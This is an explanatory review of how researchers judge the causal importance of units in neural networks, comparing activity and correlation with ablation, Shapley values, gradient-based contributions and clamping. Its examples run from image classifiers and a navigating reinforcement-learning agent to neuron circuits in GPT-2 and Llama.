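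Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest drop in accuracy for any one class well. Picking the largest of 365 class drops exaggerates a unit's importance, because some classes will drop by chance. As a check, they removed random combinations of units' signals instead of single units. This did less damage to individual classes, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

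They also tried to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, using only measures of the unit's activity. The predictions were wrong for most units, but they were right for about 38%, far more than guessing among 365 classes would achieve.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied how much of a network's ability to recognise one class depends on a few units. They ranked the 512 units in a network's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed recognition of ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When those four were removed, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the effect of removing larger sets.

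| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other classes. But Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much damage removing them caused, so the experiment doesn't test whether activity could have identified them. They did report that the important units mostly correlated positively with their classes.

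An experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches is a better test of activity. Removing the 20 units whose activity best matched the position of trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, while the buildings stayed the same. In this case, correlation did identify a group of units with real and fairly specific influence, although almost half of the tree area remained.

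A group's influence also depended on the rest of the network. Forcing 20 "door" units to be active added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) raises two objections to single-unit ablation. One is that redundancy can hide a signal's importance. The other is that the rest of the network learned to work with the removed unit present, so ablation can't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit.

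Penalising selectivity during training tests whether a network needs it. In one network, the penalty cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. In another, it raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. These results don't contradict the class-specific damage, because a network can rely on selective units even if it could have learned to do without them.

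### Sharing the output among units

To deal with redundancy, researchers can remove many combinations of units and divide the credit among them. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is a rule for doing this. It imagines adding the units to the network one at a time, records how much each one changes the output when it joins, and averages that change over every possible order:

γᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S + i) − v(S)]

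Here S is the set of units that joined before unit i, and v is the output when only the listed units are working. In the first worked example, this rule gave B1 and B2 a contribution of 0.075 each.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* that the Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties. The units' contributions add up to the total. Units that always make the same difference get equal credit, and a unit that never makes a difference gets zero. If two outputs are added together, each unit's contribution to the sum is the sum of its contributions to the two outputs.

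Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, used the rule to test how well a unit's activity reveals its contribution. The outputs they studied were signals that changed over time, so they applied the rule separately at each time step. This gave each unit a time-varying contribution that they could compare directly with its activity.

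A unit's activity and its contribution can differ even in a network with only two units. Suppose the network adds the units' activities and passes the sum through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. At step 2 below, unit 1 changes the output by 0.76 if it is added first, but by only 0.03 if it is added second, because unit 2 has already pushed the output close to its limit. Unit 1's contribution is the average of the two changes, 0.40.

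| Step | Activity of unit 1 | Activity of unit 2 | Output | Contribution of unit 1 | Contribution of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −0.76 | 0.48 | −1.24 |

Unit 1's contribution changes with unit 2's activity, even though unit 1's own activity never changes. Recording unit 1 alone could not reveal this.

Fakhar and colleagues used a larger version of this example, with 30 sine waves as inputs. When the output was the plain sum of the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave itself. Doubling the sum doubled every contribution. Passing the sum through tanh distorted the contributions, but not in the same way as applying tanh to each wave separately would have.

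### Activity and contribution in a trained network

They then tested an *echo state network*, a recurrent network in which the connections between units keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the weights from the units to the output. The network had 36 units and learned to continue the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic signal. After training, it ran on its own, feeding its output back into the units.

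The units in a 36-unit network can be removed in about 4 × 10⁴¹ different orders, so the researchers estimated the units' contributions from a random sample of those orders. To remove a unit, they set all its incoming and outgoing connections to zero. After each removal, they retrained the output weights to keep the network stable.

The correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution over time ranged from positive through zero to negative across units. The units with the most positive, the most negative and no correlation had very similar activity, but their contributions differed much more. Unit 32 was nearly silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it made a large contribution. A second network, which had 100 units and generated waves of a requested frequency, showed a similar mismatch.

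Fakhar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the network changes a unit's signal after it leaves the unit. The output weights enlarge some signals and shrink others. The unit with the largest output weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, and the unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite pattern. This held in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. Each unit's signal also passes through other units, which combine it with their own inputs and apply tanh.

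Some of these mismatches would be easy to correct. If a unit affected the output only through a negative output weight, its contribution would be an inverted copy of its activity, and anyone who knew the weight could calculate the contribution from the activity. No single weight could produce a correlation near zero, but a delay could. A wave has zero correlation with a copy of itself shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and signals in a recurrent network often take several steps to have their full effect. Comparing activity with contribution at a range of lags would show how much of the mismatch is due to timing.

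Because the output weights are retrained, a unit's contribution measures what it adds when the output layer can compensate for missing units. This can be less than the change caused by suddenly silencing the unit. The researchers report that retraining did not alter the overall pattern.

A unit's connection weights don't reliably indicate its contribution either. Dixit and colleagues trained digit classifiers with different numbers of hidden units and compared each unit's average weight with its Shapley contribution to accuracy. The two were almost uncorrelated in networks with about 50 hidden units, just enough for the task. They were highly correlated when training penalised large weights.

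Shapley contributions can find important units in larger image classifiers too. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) reports that these contributions identified important filters better than common activity-based methods. Removing the 30 filters with the highest contributions effectively destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet.

The main drawback is that the method is slow. When Dixit and colleagues applied it to a language model with 256 separately removable parts, it took almost nine days on one graphics processor, even with only 1,000 sampled orders. They also note that finding which units are redundant with each other requires an analysis of pairs, because individual contributions don't show this.

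### Calculating contributions from gradients

Gradients offer a faster way to estimate contributions. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduced CODEC, a method that uses gradients to calculate contributions and then looks for units that contribute together.

To calculate the contributions, they used a version of *Integrated Gradients*. It changes the input in small steps from a neutral baseline, such as a blank image, to the real picture. At each step, it multiplies the change in a unit's activity by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit, and then adds up the results:

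contribution of unit j ≈ Σₖ (gradient at step k) × (change in unit j at step k)

Suppose a unit's activity rises from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2. If the output's gradient is 3 at the first step and 1 at the second, the contribution is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. A simpler method, ActGrad, multiplies the final activity by the final gradient, which gives 2 × 1 = 2. This leaves out the unit's larger effect when it was less active.

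With enough steps, the contributions of all units in a layer add up to the difference between the outputs for the real picture and the baseline. Melander and colleagues used ten steps. They used the score for the class the network rated highest as the output, and added up the contributions across all positions to get one number per channel.

In tests on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had fewer channels with large contributions than with high activity in every layer examined. A highly active channel can lower the score of the chosen class, which makes its contribution negative. The channels' activity could not be negative, so activity alone doesn't show which channels lower the score.

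The next stage uses a sparse autoencoder to group channels that tend to contribute together. The autoencoder takes the list of channel contributions for one picture and approximates it by adding together patterns learned from all the pictures. Each pattern gives a weight to every channel, and the channels with high weights form a group. The autoencoder sets weak matches to zero, so only a few patterns describe each picture. Melander and colleagues used only positive contributions for this stage.

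Although the autoencoder is trained without class labels, the strength of its patterns followed the picture's class more closely than individual channels did. On average, the patterns accounted for 85% of the variation in contributions. A second set of autoencoders, trained on activity instead, accounted for 84% of the variation in activity, close enough to compare the two sets of patterns fairly.

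### Removing activity groups and contribution groups

For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers found the contribution group whose strength correlated best with that class. They removed the group's highest-weighted channels and compared accuracy on the target class with accuracy on a randomly chosen other class. They then did the same with activity groups.

Eliminating recognition of the target class took fewer channel removals with contribution groups than with activity groups. For the class "black widow", the researchers selected channels from the two best-correlated contribution groups. Removing 2% of channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. When the researchers instead kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows but little else.

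Contributions have a built-in advantage in this comparison because gradients, unlike recordings of activity, include information about all the weights between a channel and the output. The difference between the two kinds of group is therefore a rough measure of what a map loses by leaving out the downstream connections. Gradients are only a calculation, so the removals are needed to establish that the selected channels influence the answer.

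### Late layers of a vision transformer

The contrast was sharper in ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images by splitting them into patches, which it uses as tokens. Melander and colleagues examined the running total that each block passes to the next and treated each of its dimensions as a channel.

In the deeper half of the network, removing an activity group harmed other classes more than the class it correlated with. Activity groups correlated more strongly with their classes than contribution groups did, and their correlation kept rising with depth. But in the last layers, removing activity groups became even less selective for the right class, while removing contribution groups mostly became more selective, so choosing groups by correlation would have picked the wrong ones.

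This result shows that activity isn't always most informative near the output, even though few layers remain there to transform the signal. Melander and colleagues suggest that the most active features in late layers may suppress the class they represent, much as some inhibitory neurons respond to a visual feature and dampen the response to it. If so, removing an activity group should raise the score of its class. The experiment compared accuracy rather than class scores, so it doesn't directly confirm this explanation.

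The test was also fairly small, with six trials per layer, ten target classes per trial and ten pictures per class. Contribution groups were less effective here than in ResNet-50, perhaps because summing contributions across patches works less well for transformers.

Melander and colleagues also tested two other parts of each block, the attention layer and the multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Removing either part entirely from a single block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the running total carries information around the removed part. Contribution groups still targeted classes better than activity groups in many later layers. In the last perceptron layers, however, both kinds lost their effect even though they still correlated strongly with their classes.

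### Changing receptive fields in a model retina

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to existing three-layer networks that predict how retinal ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Earlier work had shown that the hidden units in such models resemble recorded retinal interneurons, the cells that pass signals to the ganglion cells.

Different groups of hidden units drove the model's ganglion cells at different times. When several groups drove a cell at once, the light pattern that most affected the cell changed with the combination. Sometimes it was the familiar centre and surround, and sometimes an oriented or textured pattern. A spike-triggered average would blend these patterns into one. The results are predictions about the retina, which experimenters could test by stimulating or silencing real interneurons.

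### Why two rules can disagree about the same unit

Contribution rules rest on different assumptions, and even a simple network can show the consequences. Suppose the output is the sum of two units' activities, capped at 1. Unit 1 has an activity of 1 and unit 2 has an activity of 3, so either alone is enough to produce the maximum output.

| Rule | Assumption | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
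| Remove one unit | All other units keep working | 0 | 0 |
| ActGrad | The output's final gradient applies all the way down to zero activity | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Both units rise from zero together, in proportion | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value | Every order of adding the units counts equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Removing both units lowers the output by 1. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divide that effect between the units differently. With Integrated Gradients, the output reaches its limit when unit 1 is at 0.25 and unit 2 is at 0.75, and neither unit gets credit for rising further. The Shapley value depends only on whether each unit is present, not on how quickly it rises.

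Integrated Gradients also gives different results for different paths. If unit 1 reached its full activity before unit 2 became active, unit 1 would get all the credit. The method was originally designed to assign credit to inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that several versions for internal units now exist, and that they need not keep the properties that justified the original. One version raises the hidden units in a straight line from their baseline values. The version in CODEC changes the picture in a straight line and lets the hidden units follow whatever path results.

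In a fully linear network, ActGrad and Integrated Gradients agree. The Shapley value agrees with them if removing a unit means setting it to the same baseline. Nonlinear steps such as tanh or an upper limit make the rules give different results.

The replacement value also matters. In a network trained on small photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activity did more damage than setting them to zero. A unit's average can be a value it rarely or never takes. For example, a unit that has zero activity for 99% of pictures and an activity of 10 for the rest averages 0.1.

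Rules can also differ in the output they measure. The bed unit had almost no effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on accuracy for youth hostels, and both measurements were correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to inputs, similarly traces disagreements to the methods' axioms, how they define a missing feature, or the path they use, rather than to their mathematical sophistication.

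In the echo state network, whether a unit's activity matches its contribution can depend on the rule used to divide the output among units. The network's output is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by its output weight. One legitimate rule treats each of these products as the unit's contribution, which makes every contribution a scaled copy of the unit's activity. The Shapley contributions add up to the same output, but they also include the effects a unit has through other units.

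The best rule for predicting the result of an intervention is the one that matches the intervention. In the two-unit example, silencing only unit 1 should leave the output unchanged, even though unit 1 could produce the entire output by itself.

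## A navigating agent whose best location neurons do not steer it most

The studies of image classifiers measured a unit's influence mainly by how much accuracy fell without it. In a network that controls movement, influence can be measured more specifically, because silencing a neuron can change where the network stops. Hawes and Nolan (2024), in *Reverse engineering recurrent network models reveals mechanisms for location memory*, trained recurrent networks to find a hidden reward on a track, a task adapted from one they had earlier taught to mice. A small group of neurons was important for carrying speed information through the network, but traditional neuroscience methods did not identify them. In September 2026, Hawes and Nolan followed up with a larger set of interventions and compared how well neurons' activity follows location with how much those neurons affect stopping.

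### Stopping at an unmarked reward

The simulated track is 200 units long. Black boxes cover the first and last 30 units, and the reward zone runs from 95 to 105. At each time step, the agent chooses to stop or go. If it goes, it moves forward at a random speed. It earns the reward by stopping in the zone, and it returns to the start when it reaches the end of the track.

The agent receives its latest speed and three on-off signals that show whether it is in a black box, whether it has just received a reward, and whether a cue is on. On cued trials, the cue is on while the agent is in the reward zone. On uncued trials, the cue stays off, so the agent has to work out its location by adding up its speed over time, which is called path integration.

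An agent could also learn to stop after a fixed number of steps. To rule this out, the researchers halved or doubled the speeds. At half speed, an agent that counted steps from the end of the first black box would cover 35 units instead of 70 and stop near position 65, well short of the reward. Where the agents stopped indicated that they were adding up speed instead of counting steps.

The researchers trained 162 models by reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts its weights to earn more reward. There were 54 designs, with different numbers of neurons, layers and activation functions, and three random starting points for each. In 92 models, the average reward exceeded 95% of the maximum. Most of the detailed results come from one agent with 512 recurrent neurons, whose activity follows the rule

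h(t) = f(W · h(t − 1) + U · x(t))

Here h is the list of the neurons' activities, x is the list of inputs, W and U are weights, and f sets negative values to zero. Four decoder layers then turn h into scores for stopping and going.

### A loop of activity that follows location

The activity of 512 neurons could vary in 512 independent ways, but in the trained agent most of the variation followed a few patterns. Principal component analysis finds such patterns. The first component is the pattern across neurons that accounts for the most variance, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains. The value of component k at a given moment is

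z_k = v_k · (h − m)

where m holds each neuron's mean activity and v_k holds the *loadings*, one number per neuron that gives the neuron's part in the pattern. A neuron with a large loading rises or falls strongly when the component changes.

As the agent ran along the track, the values of the first two components traced a loop, and a simple decoder could read the agent's location from them. On the stretch before the reward zone, the activity stayed roughly constant when the speed input was zero, so the network preserved the agent's location while the agent stood still.

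So far this result is correlational. The loop could be a by-product of the computation that decides when to stop, as A's firing was a by-product of the shared state in the worked example.

### Clamping the components

To test whether the loop affects behaviour, the researchers used a *low-dimensional activity clamp*, which held components at chosen values while the agent ran.

1. Record 5,000 time steps of normal activity and calculate the components.
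2. At each step of a new run, subtract the neurons' means and calculate the value of every component.
3. Replace the values of the chosen components and leave the others as they are.
4. Convert the component values back into 512 neuron activities and add the means again.
5. Pass the altered activity to the decoder layers and to the network's own next step.

Suppose a network has two neurons, each with a mean of 1, and the first component has loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. If the activities are 2.6 and 2.2, the component's value is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 2. Clamping the component moves each neuron in proportion to its loading, so clamping it to 1 changes the activities to 1.8 and 1.6, and clamping it to 0 returns both neurons to their means.

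The researchers clamped the first two components to the values they normally have at each of 100 places on the track. The chosen values predictably directed the agent's stopping. Because the clamp is an intervention, this is good evidence that the pattern affects behaviour and isn't just a by-product. They also applied the clamps to the 92 successful models.

The network's shared state is therefore a cause of the behaviour, as S was a cause of C's firing in the worked example. But the clamp moves hundreds of neurons together, so it doesn't show which of them produce the effect.

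### A small component with a large effect

The researchers also clamped single components to zero. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1% of the variance in the main agent's activity, yet clamping it cut performance on uncued trials by 93%.

The clamp may simply have broken the network. In the two-neuron example, clamping the component to −2 would give activities of −0.6 and −0.2, which neurons of this kind cannot produce on their own. Such abnormal activity could disrupt stopping even if the component normally has no role in it. To check for this, the researchers compared the clamped network's loop and its neurons' activity with those of the unaltered network and those of a network disturbed more crudely, by multiplying all its recurrent weights by 1.1. They concluded that the clamp kept the network within its normal operating range. This makes a general breakdown less likely but doesn't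 rule it out, because each neuron can stay within its usual range while the combination of activities is one that never normally occurs.

A small component can matter because its variance, like a unit's activity in the echo state network, doesn't show how strongly later calculations depend on it. If the output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, with weights w, clamping component k to zero changes the output by

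−(w · v_k) · z_k

Suppose a large component typically varies by 3 units and has an output weight of 0.1, while a small one varies by 1 unit and has an output weight of 1. The large component has nine times the variance, but removing it changes the output by about 0.3, compared with 1 for the small one.

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, showed that training can produce networks of both kinds. They trained recurrent networks to generate a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. In a network that started with small output weights, the two largest components of the activity accounted for 99% of the variation in the output. In one that started with large output weights, they accounted for 0.5%, and it took eight components to exceed 90%. Yet in both networks, four or five components held 90% of the variance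 in the activity.

In the network with large output weights, the two main components rotated in the same direction whichever way the output turned. Smaller components produced the correct rotation, so someone who studied only the main two would have missed what controlled the output.

The navigating agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its two largest components do control stopping, but four nonlinear layers separate its recurrent neurons from its actions, so the simple formula is only a guide. Its activity also feeds back at every step, so a small component can also affect actions indirectly by changing the large ones.

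The researchers found evidence of such a route in the agent's weights. They split the recurrent weight matrix into 512 modes, each of which responds to one pattern of activity and produces another, and rebuilt the network from only the strongest modes. A few modes were enough to reproduce the loop, but accurate stopping at unfamiliar speeds required many more. The weaker modes corrected errors in the location signal. Performance fell when the researchers cut the connections from these weaker modes to the two location-tracking modes, but uncued reward stayed above 99% when they cut the inputs to the weaker modes.

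A second agent, trained to navigate a two-dimensional maze, showed the same correction. The researchers changed its speed input for a single step and measured how far the strongest mode's activity then deviated from its expected value. The error was below 0.2 when all the modes were present, but exceeded 1.0 in some cases when only two remained. The experiment shows how signals outside the dominant pattern can keep that pattern accurate. It doesn't establish that the sixth component works this way, because the modes describe the connections and are not the same as the components of the activity.

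### How far one neuron moves the stop

To measure the influence of single neurons, the researchers gave each one a *displacement score*. They fed the network a prepared sequence of inputs with a constant speed of 1, so that the agent's own choices couldn't alter what it received. They then calculated the probability of stopping at each location, first with the network intact and then with one neuron's signals to the recurrent layer set to zero. If x₀ is the location where stopping is most likely in the intact network, and xᵢ is that location with neuron i silenced, then

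displacement of neuron i = xᵢ − x₀

For example, if the most likely stopping place moves from 100 to 112, the displacement is 12 units and the agent would usually miss the reward zone.

The neuron kept its direct connections to the decoder layers, so the score measures only its effect through the recurrent network. The score also does not capture changes that leave the peak in place. If silencing a neuron halves the chance of stopping at 100, but 100 is still the most likely place, the neuron's displacement is zero. The researchers measured changes in the peak's height and width separately.

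### Neurons with similar activity and different influence

They compared displacement with two measures based on recordings. One was location correlation, the correlation of a neuron's activity with the agent's location between the first black box and the reward zone. The other was the neuron's loading on the leading components, especially the second component.

Correlation with location is weak evidence that a unit plays a role in navigation. When image classifiers process views of a virtual room, many of their units meet the usual criteria for place cells, the brain cells that fire at particular locations. The same is true of classifiers with random, untrained weights. A unit's activity can follow location simply because its inputs change with location.

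In the navigating agent, neurons with similar activity along the track, or similar loadings, could differ greatly in how much they affected stopping. To check this within matched groups, the researchers took the 16 neurons most correlated with location and silenced either the eight with higher displacement scores or the eight with lower ones. They did the same with the ten neurons that loaded most strongly on the second component, silencing five at a time. These comparisons are useful because all the neurons in each group look important from their correlations.

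Scaling the output of the eight neurons with the highest displacement scores, less than 2% of the total, was enough to shift the agent's average stopping place predictably. The researchers also silenced increasing numbers of neurons in different orders and counted how many it took to halve the reward. It took more neurons when they were chosen by their loadings than when they were chosen by displacement.

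Displacement had an advantage in this comparison because it is itself measured by silencing neurons. The test wasn't entirely circular, since the researchers calculated the scores one neuron at a time with fixed inputs, then altered groups of neurons while the agent moved freely. Still, the main lesson is that the loadings are not a good substitute for an experiment. If they were, ranking by loading would have found the influential neurons about as efficiently as ranking by displacement.

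The clamp could succeed even though the loadings failed. Suppose four neurons each have a mean activity of zero, a current activity of 1 and a loading of 0.5 on one component. The table shows three networks whose output depends on these neurons in different ways.

| Output change per unit of activity in neurons 1 to 4 | Clamp the component to zero | Silence neuron 1 | Silence neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
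| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2, 2, −1, −1 | −2 | −2 | +1 |

The clamp has the same effect in all three networks because it changes all four neurons at once. The neurons' recordings and loadings would also be identical. Only intervening on the neurons individually shows whether each neuron contributes a little, one produces the whole effect, or some counteract the others.

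Recordings can nevertheless pick out a group with a large effect. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It identified 59 channels whose activity predicts the future moves of the boxes or the player. Intervening on all 59 lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. A further experiment changed the channels' activity directly and found strong effects for every group except the channels for the player's own movement, although those channels also predict moves. Like the clamp, the first intervention tested the channels together, so its result doesn't rank individual channels.

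### From single neurons to groups

Displacement scores for single neurons predicted group effects well enough to steer the main agent, but this doesn't mean single-neuron effects can simply be added. If silencing one neuron moves the stop 5 units later and silencing another moves it 5 units earlier, silencing both may leave it where it was. Redundant neurons could also each score zero. Ranking neurons by displacement can therefore find an influential group without showing that the low-ranked neurons are unimportant.

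*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example of redundancy in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Removing two units together made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes, all of which it had classified correctly when either unit was removed alone. Removing units one at a time had also suggested that class-selective units in image classifiers matter no more than others for overall accuracy, but *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes work in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

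How common such joint effects are depends on the network and on what one measures. In *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, Towlson and Barabási (2019) used the worm's wiring diagram to predict how removing each possible pair among 279 neurons would affect the number of body muscles that its touch-sensitive neurons could control independently. The number fell for 5,428 of the 38,781 pairs. In 5,370 of these, removing at least one of the two neurons alone would also have reduced it. Apart from one trivial case in which the pair supplied all the input, only 57 pairs reduced the number when neither neuron would have done so alone.

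By this measure, the effects of single removals predict most of the effects of removing pairs. But the calculation determines only whether the muscles can be controlled independently, so it does not detect any loss of strength or coordination. Towlson and Barabási also cite an earlier experiment on living worms, in which destroying two classes of neurons together stopped the worms from moving backwards, but destroying either class alone did not.

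The most direct test of single-neuron scores used another small agent. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a 19-neuron network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and each connection alone, then in many combinations, and ranked the elements by their Shapley contributions.

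The two rankings differed. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley contribution, but removing it alone had little effect. Removing only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single removal, even though removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did no harm.

This happens because of how neuron 0 is wired. It selects "no action", and one of the network's inputs excites it, but an inhibitory connection to itself normally keeps it quiet. Without that connection, neuron 0 became too active and the player froze. Removing the excitatory input as well restored the score, because nothing was left to overactivate the neuron. Removing neuron 0 entirely had the same effect.

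A correlational check would have wrongly supported the single-removal ranking. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each removal changed the correlations among all the neurons. The removals that changed the correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley contributions.

Single removals, like displacement scores, measure a neuron's effect only when the rest of the network is intact. The main navigating agent has 130,816 possible pairs of neurons and about 10¹⁷ possible groups of eight, which is too many to test exhaustively. A practical check is to predict a group's effect from its members' scores, then silence the group and compare the result with the prediction.

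### Other agents and other training runs

The researchers repeated some of the silencing experiments in other models with different random starting points and designs, comparing neurons chosen by displacement, by location correlation and at random. The comparison with component loadings and the figure of 93% for the sixth component come from the main agent.

Results from one agent are enough to show that a neuron's loading doesn't guarantee its influence, but not how common such mismatches are. The number of neurons needed to steer an agent could also vary a lot with its size and design. Because the analysis orders components by variance, a pattern with the same role as this agent's sixth component might come fourth in another agent or be spread over several components.

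Schuessler and colleagues' results give a reason to expect such differences. Networks trained on the same task from different random starting points developed less similar activity when small components controlled the output than when the main components did. The task fixed the required output but left the main components freer to vary when they did not control it. The size of the difference depended on the task, and each comparison used only five networks.

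The agent's task is also unusually simple, with one decision to make and one quantity to track. A single number, the most likely stopping place, captures much of what can go wrong when a neuron is silenced.

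## Language models: single neurons, redundancy and the limits of ablation

A language model choosing between "a" and "an" has two options, like the agent choosing between stopping and going, but the right article depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. Researchers who studied this choice in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, traced much of it to a single neuron.

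### A neuron for "an"

They first needed a prompt that made GPT-2 Large predict "an". Given a prompt about climbing an apple tree and picking something, the model assigned "an" a probability of 64%. When "lemon" replaced "apple", it predicted "a".

They then used *activation patching*, which copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on the lemon prompt, replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity from the apple prompt, and measured the gap between the logits of "an" and "a", the scores the model gives those tokens before converting them into probabilities. Patching a single neuron in layer 31 recovered 50% of the apple prompt's gap. Patching all the neurons in that layer's multilayer perceptron recovered 49%, so the other neurons added nothing on balance.

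The researchers also checked the correlation across about 10 million tokens of varied text. The model predicted "an" more often when the neuron was more active, and always did so at the highest activity levels. This correlation alone would also fit a neuron that merely registers a choice made elsewhere in the network, but the patching result is evidence against that. The neuron's output weights closely match the direction that raises the logit of "an", which also explains its effect.

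The researchers did not silence the neuron, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-2 needs it. The output weights of several other neurons also favour "an".

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found a large family of similar neurons in late layers. Many promote a set of related tokens, such as single-digit numbers, while others, usually in even later layers, suppress such a set. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) takes groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are both necessary and sufficient for certain predictions and sorts them by function. One category covers grammatical choices such as "a" or "an".

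### A readable unit that the model can do without

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built a 125-million-parameter language model in which some units have an explicit logical form. Each of these units combines two signals, A and B, that range from 0 to 1, and outputs A·B ("A and B") and A·(1 − B) ("A and not B"). The logical units take up a quarter of each perceptron's budget.

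Fewer than ten units in the whole model clearly used both signals in a way a person could interpret. In the clearest unit, A was high mostly for common tokens such as "the" and commas, and B separated these from content words such as "Nintendo".

Silencing this unit, or flipping its B signal, changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats. The error on a token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. An increase of 0.001 nats would lower a probability of 50% to 49.95%.

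Oskin then removed the distinction between function words and content words from the layer's whole output. That output is a list of 768 numbers, h, and the distinction corresponds to a direction u, a list of the same length scaled to length 1. Removing the direction replaces h with

h − (h · u) u

This removes the signal from every unit that carries it. It raised the error 148 times as much as removing a random direction did, and the increase was concentrated at function words. For a second unit, which marked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

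These ratios don't show how large the damage was. Activity may vary very little along a random direction, in which case removing that direction does almost no damage. A stricter control would use random directions along which activity varies as much as along the chosen one.

Silencing all the logical units in the first layer raised the error by 2.23 nats, and silencing them in every layer raised it by 5.16 nats. The single-layer effects add up to only about 3.5 nats, a gap that redundancy between layers would produce. But silencing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised the error by 4.63 nats, so much of the damage was not specific to the logical units.

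### Why a dispensable unit can still be informative

Suppose 50 units carry a signal that is present at 10% of tokens. Each unit fires with probability 0.9 when the signal is present and 0.01 when it is absent, independently of the others. A later layer responds if at least 25 of the 50 units fire.

When any one of these units fires, the probability that the signal is present rises from 10% to 91%, so the unit's firing predicts the later layer's response well. Silencing that unit lowers the average number of units firing during the signal from 45 to 44.1. That is still far above 25, so the response hardly ever changes. Silencing all 50 units stops the response.

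A unit with no connection to the later layer could fire in exactly the same way, and silencing it alone would also change nothing. The difference appears only when the experimenter silences many units together. Silencing 50 unconnected units would still leave the response unchanged.

### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that some units are much harder to do without. They look for *circuits*, small sets of components that can produce a behaviour largely on their own.

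They first tested whether Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". D is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Using 300 pairs of sentences, the researchers gave each neuron the score

score = (activity on the original sentence − activity on the altered one) × gradient of D

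A method called RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that holds parts of its nonlinear steps fixed. It needs one backward pass through the network, while the version of Integrated Gradients it was compared with needs ten.

They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. *Faithfulness* measures how well the circuit works when every neuron outside it is set to its mean:

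faithfulness = (D with only the circuit − D₀) / (D for the full model − D₀)

D₀ is the value of D when every neuron is set to its mean. *Completeness* uses the same formula but sets the circuit's neurons to their means and leaves the others working. An ideal circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. For example, if D is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit alone, 0.2 without the circuit and 0 with every neuron at its mean, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

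About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The model has about 459,000 such neurons. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. The remaining neurons could not perform the task without the circuit, so the completeness score limits how much redundancy could lie outside it, though it does not show that each of the 200 neurons matters.

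The researchers then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them by hand into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Multiplying a group's activity by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group's activity did not change the top answer, even though its neurons had high scores and fitting descriptions.

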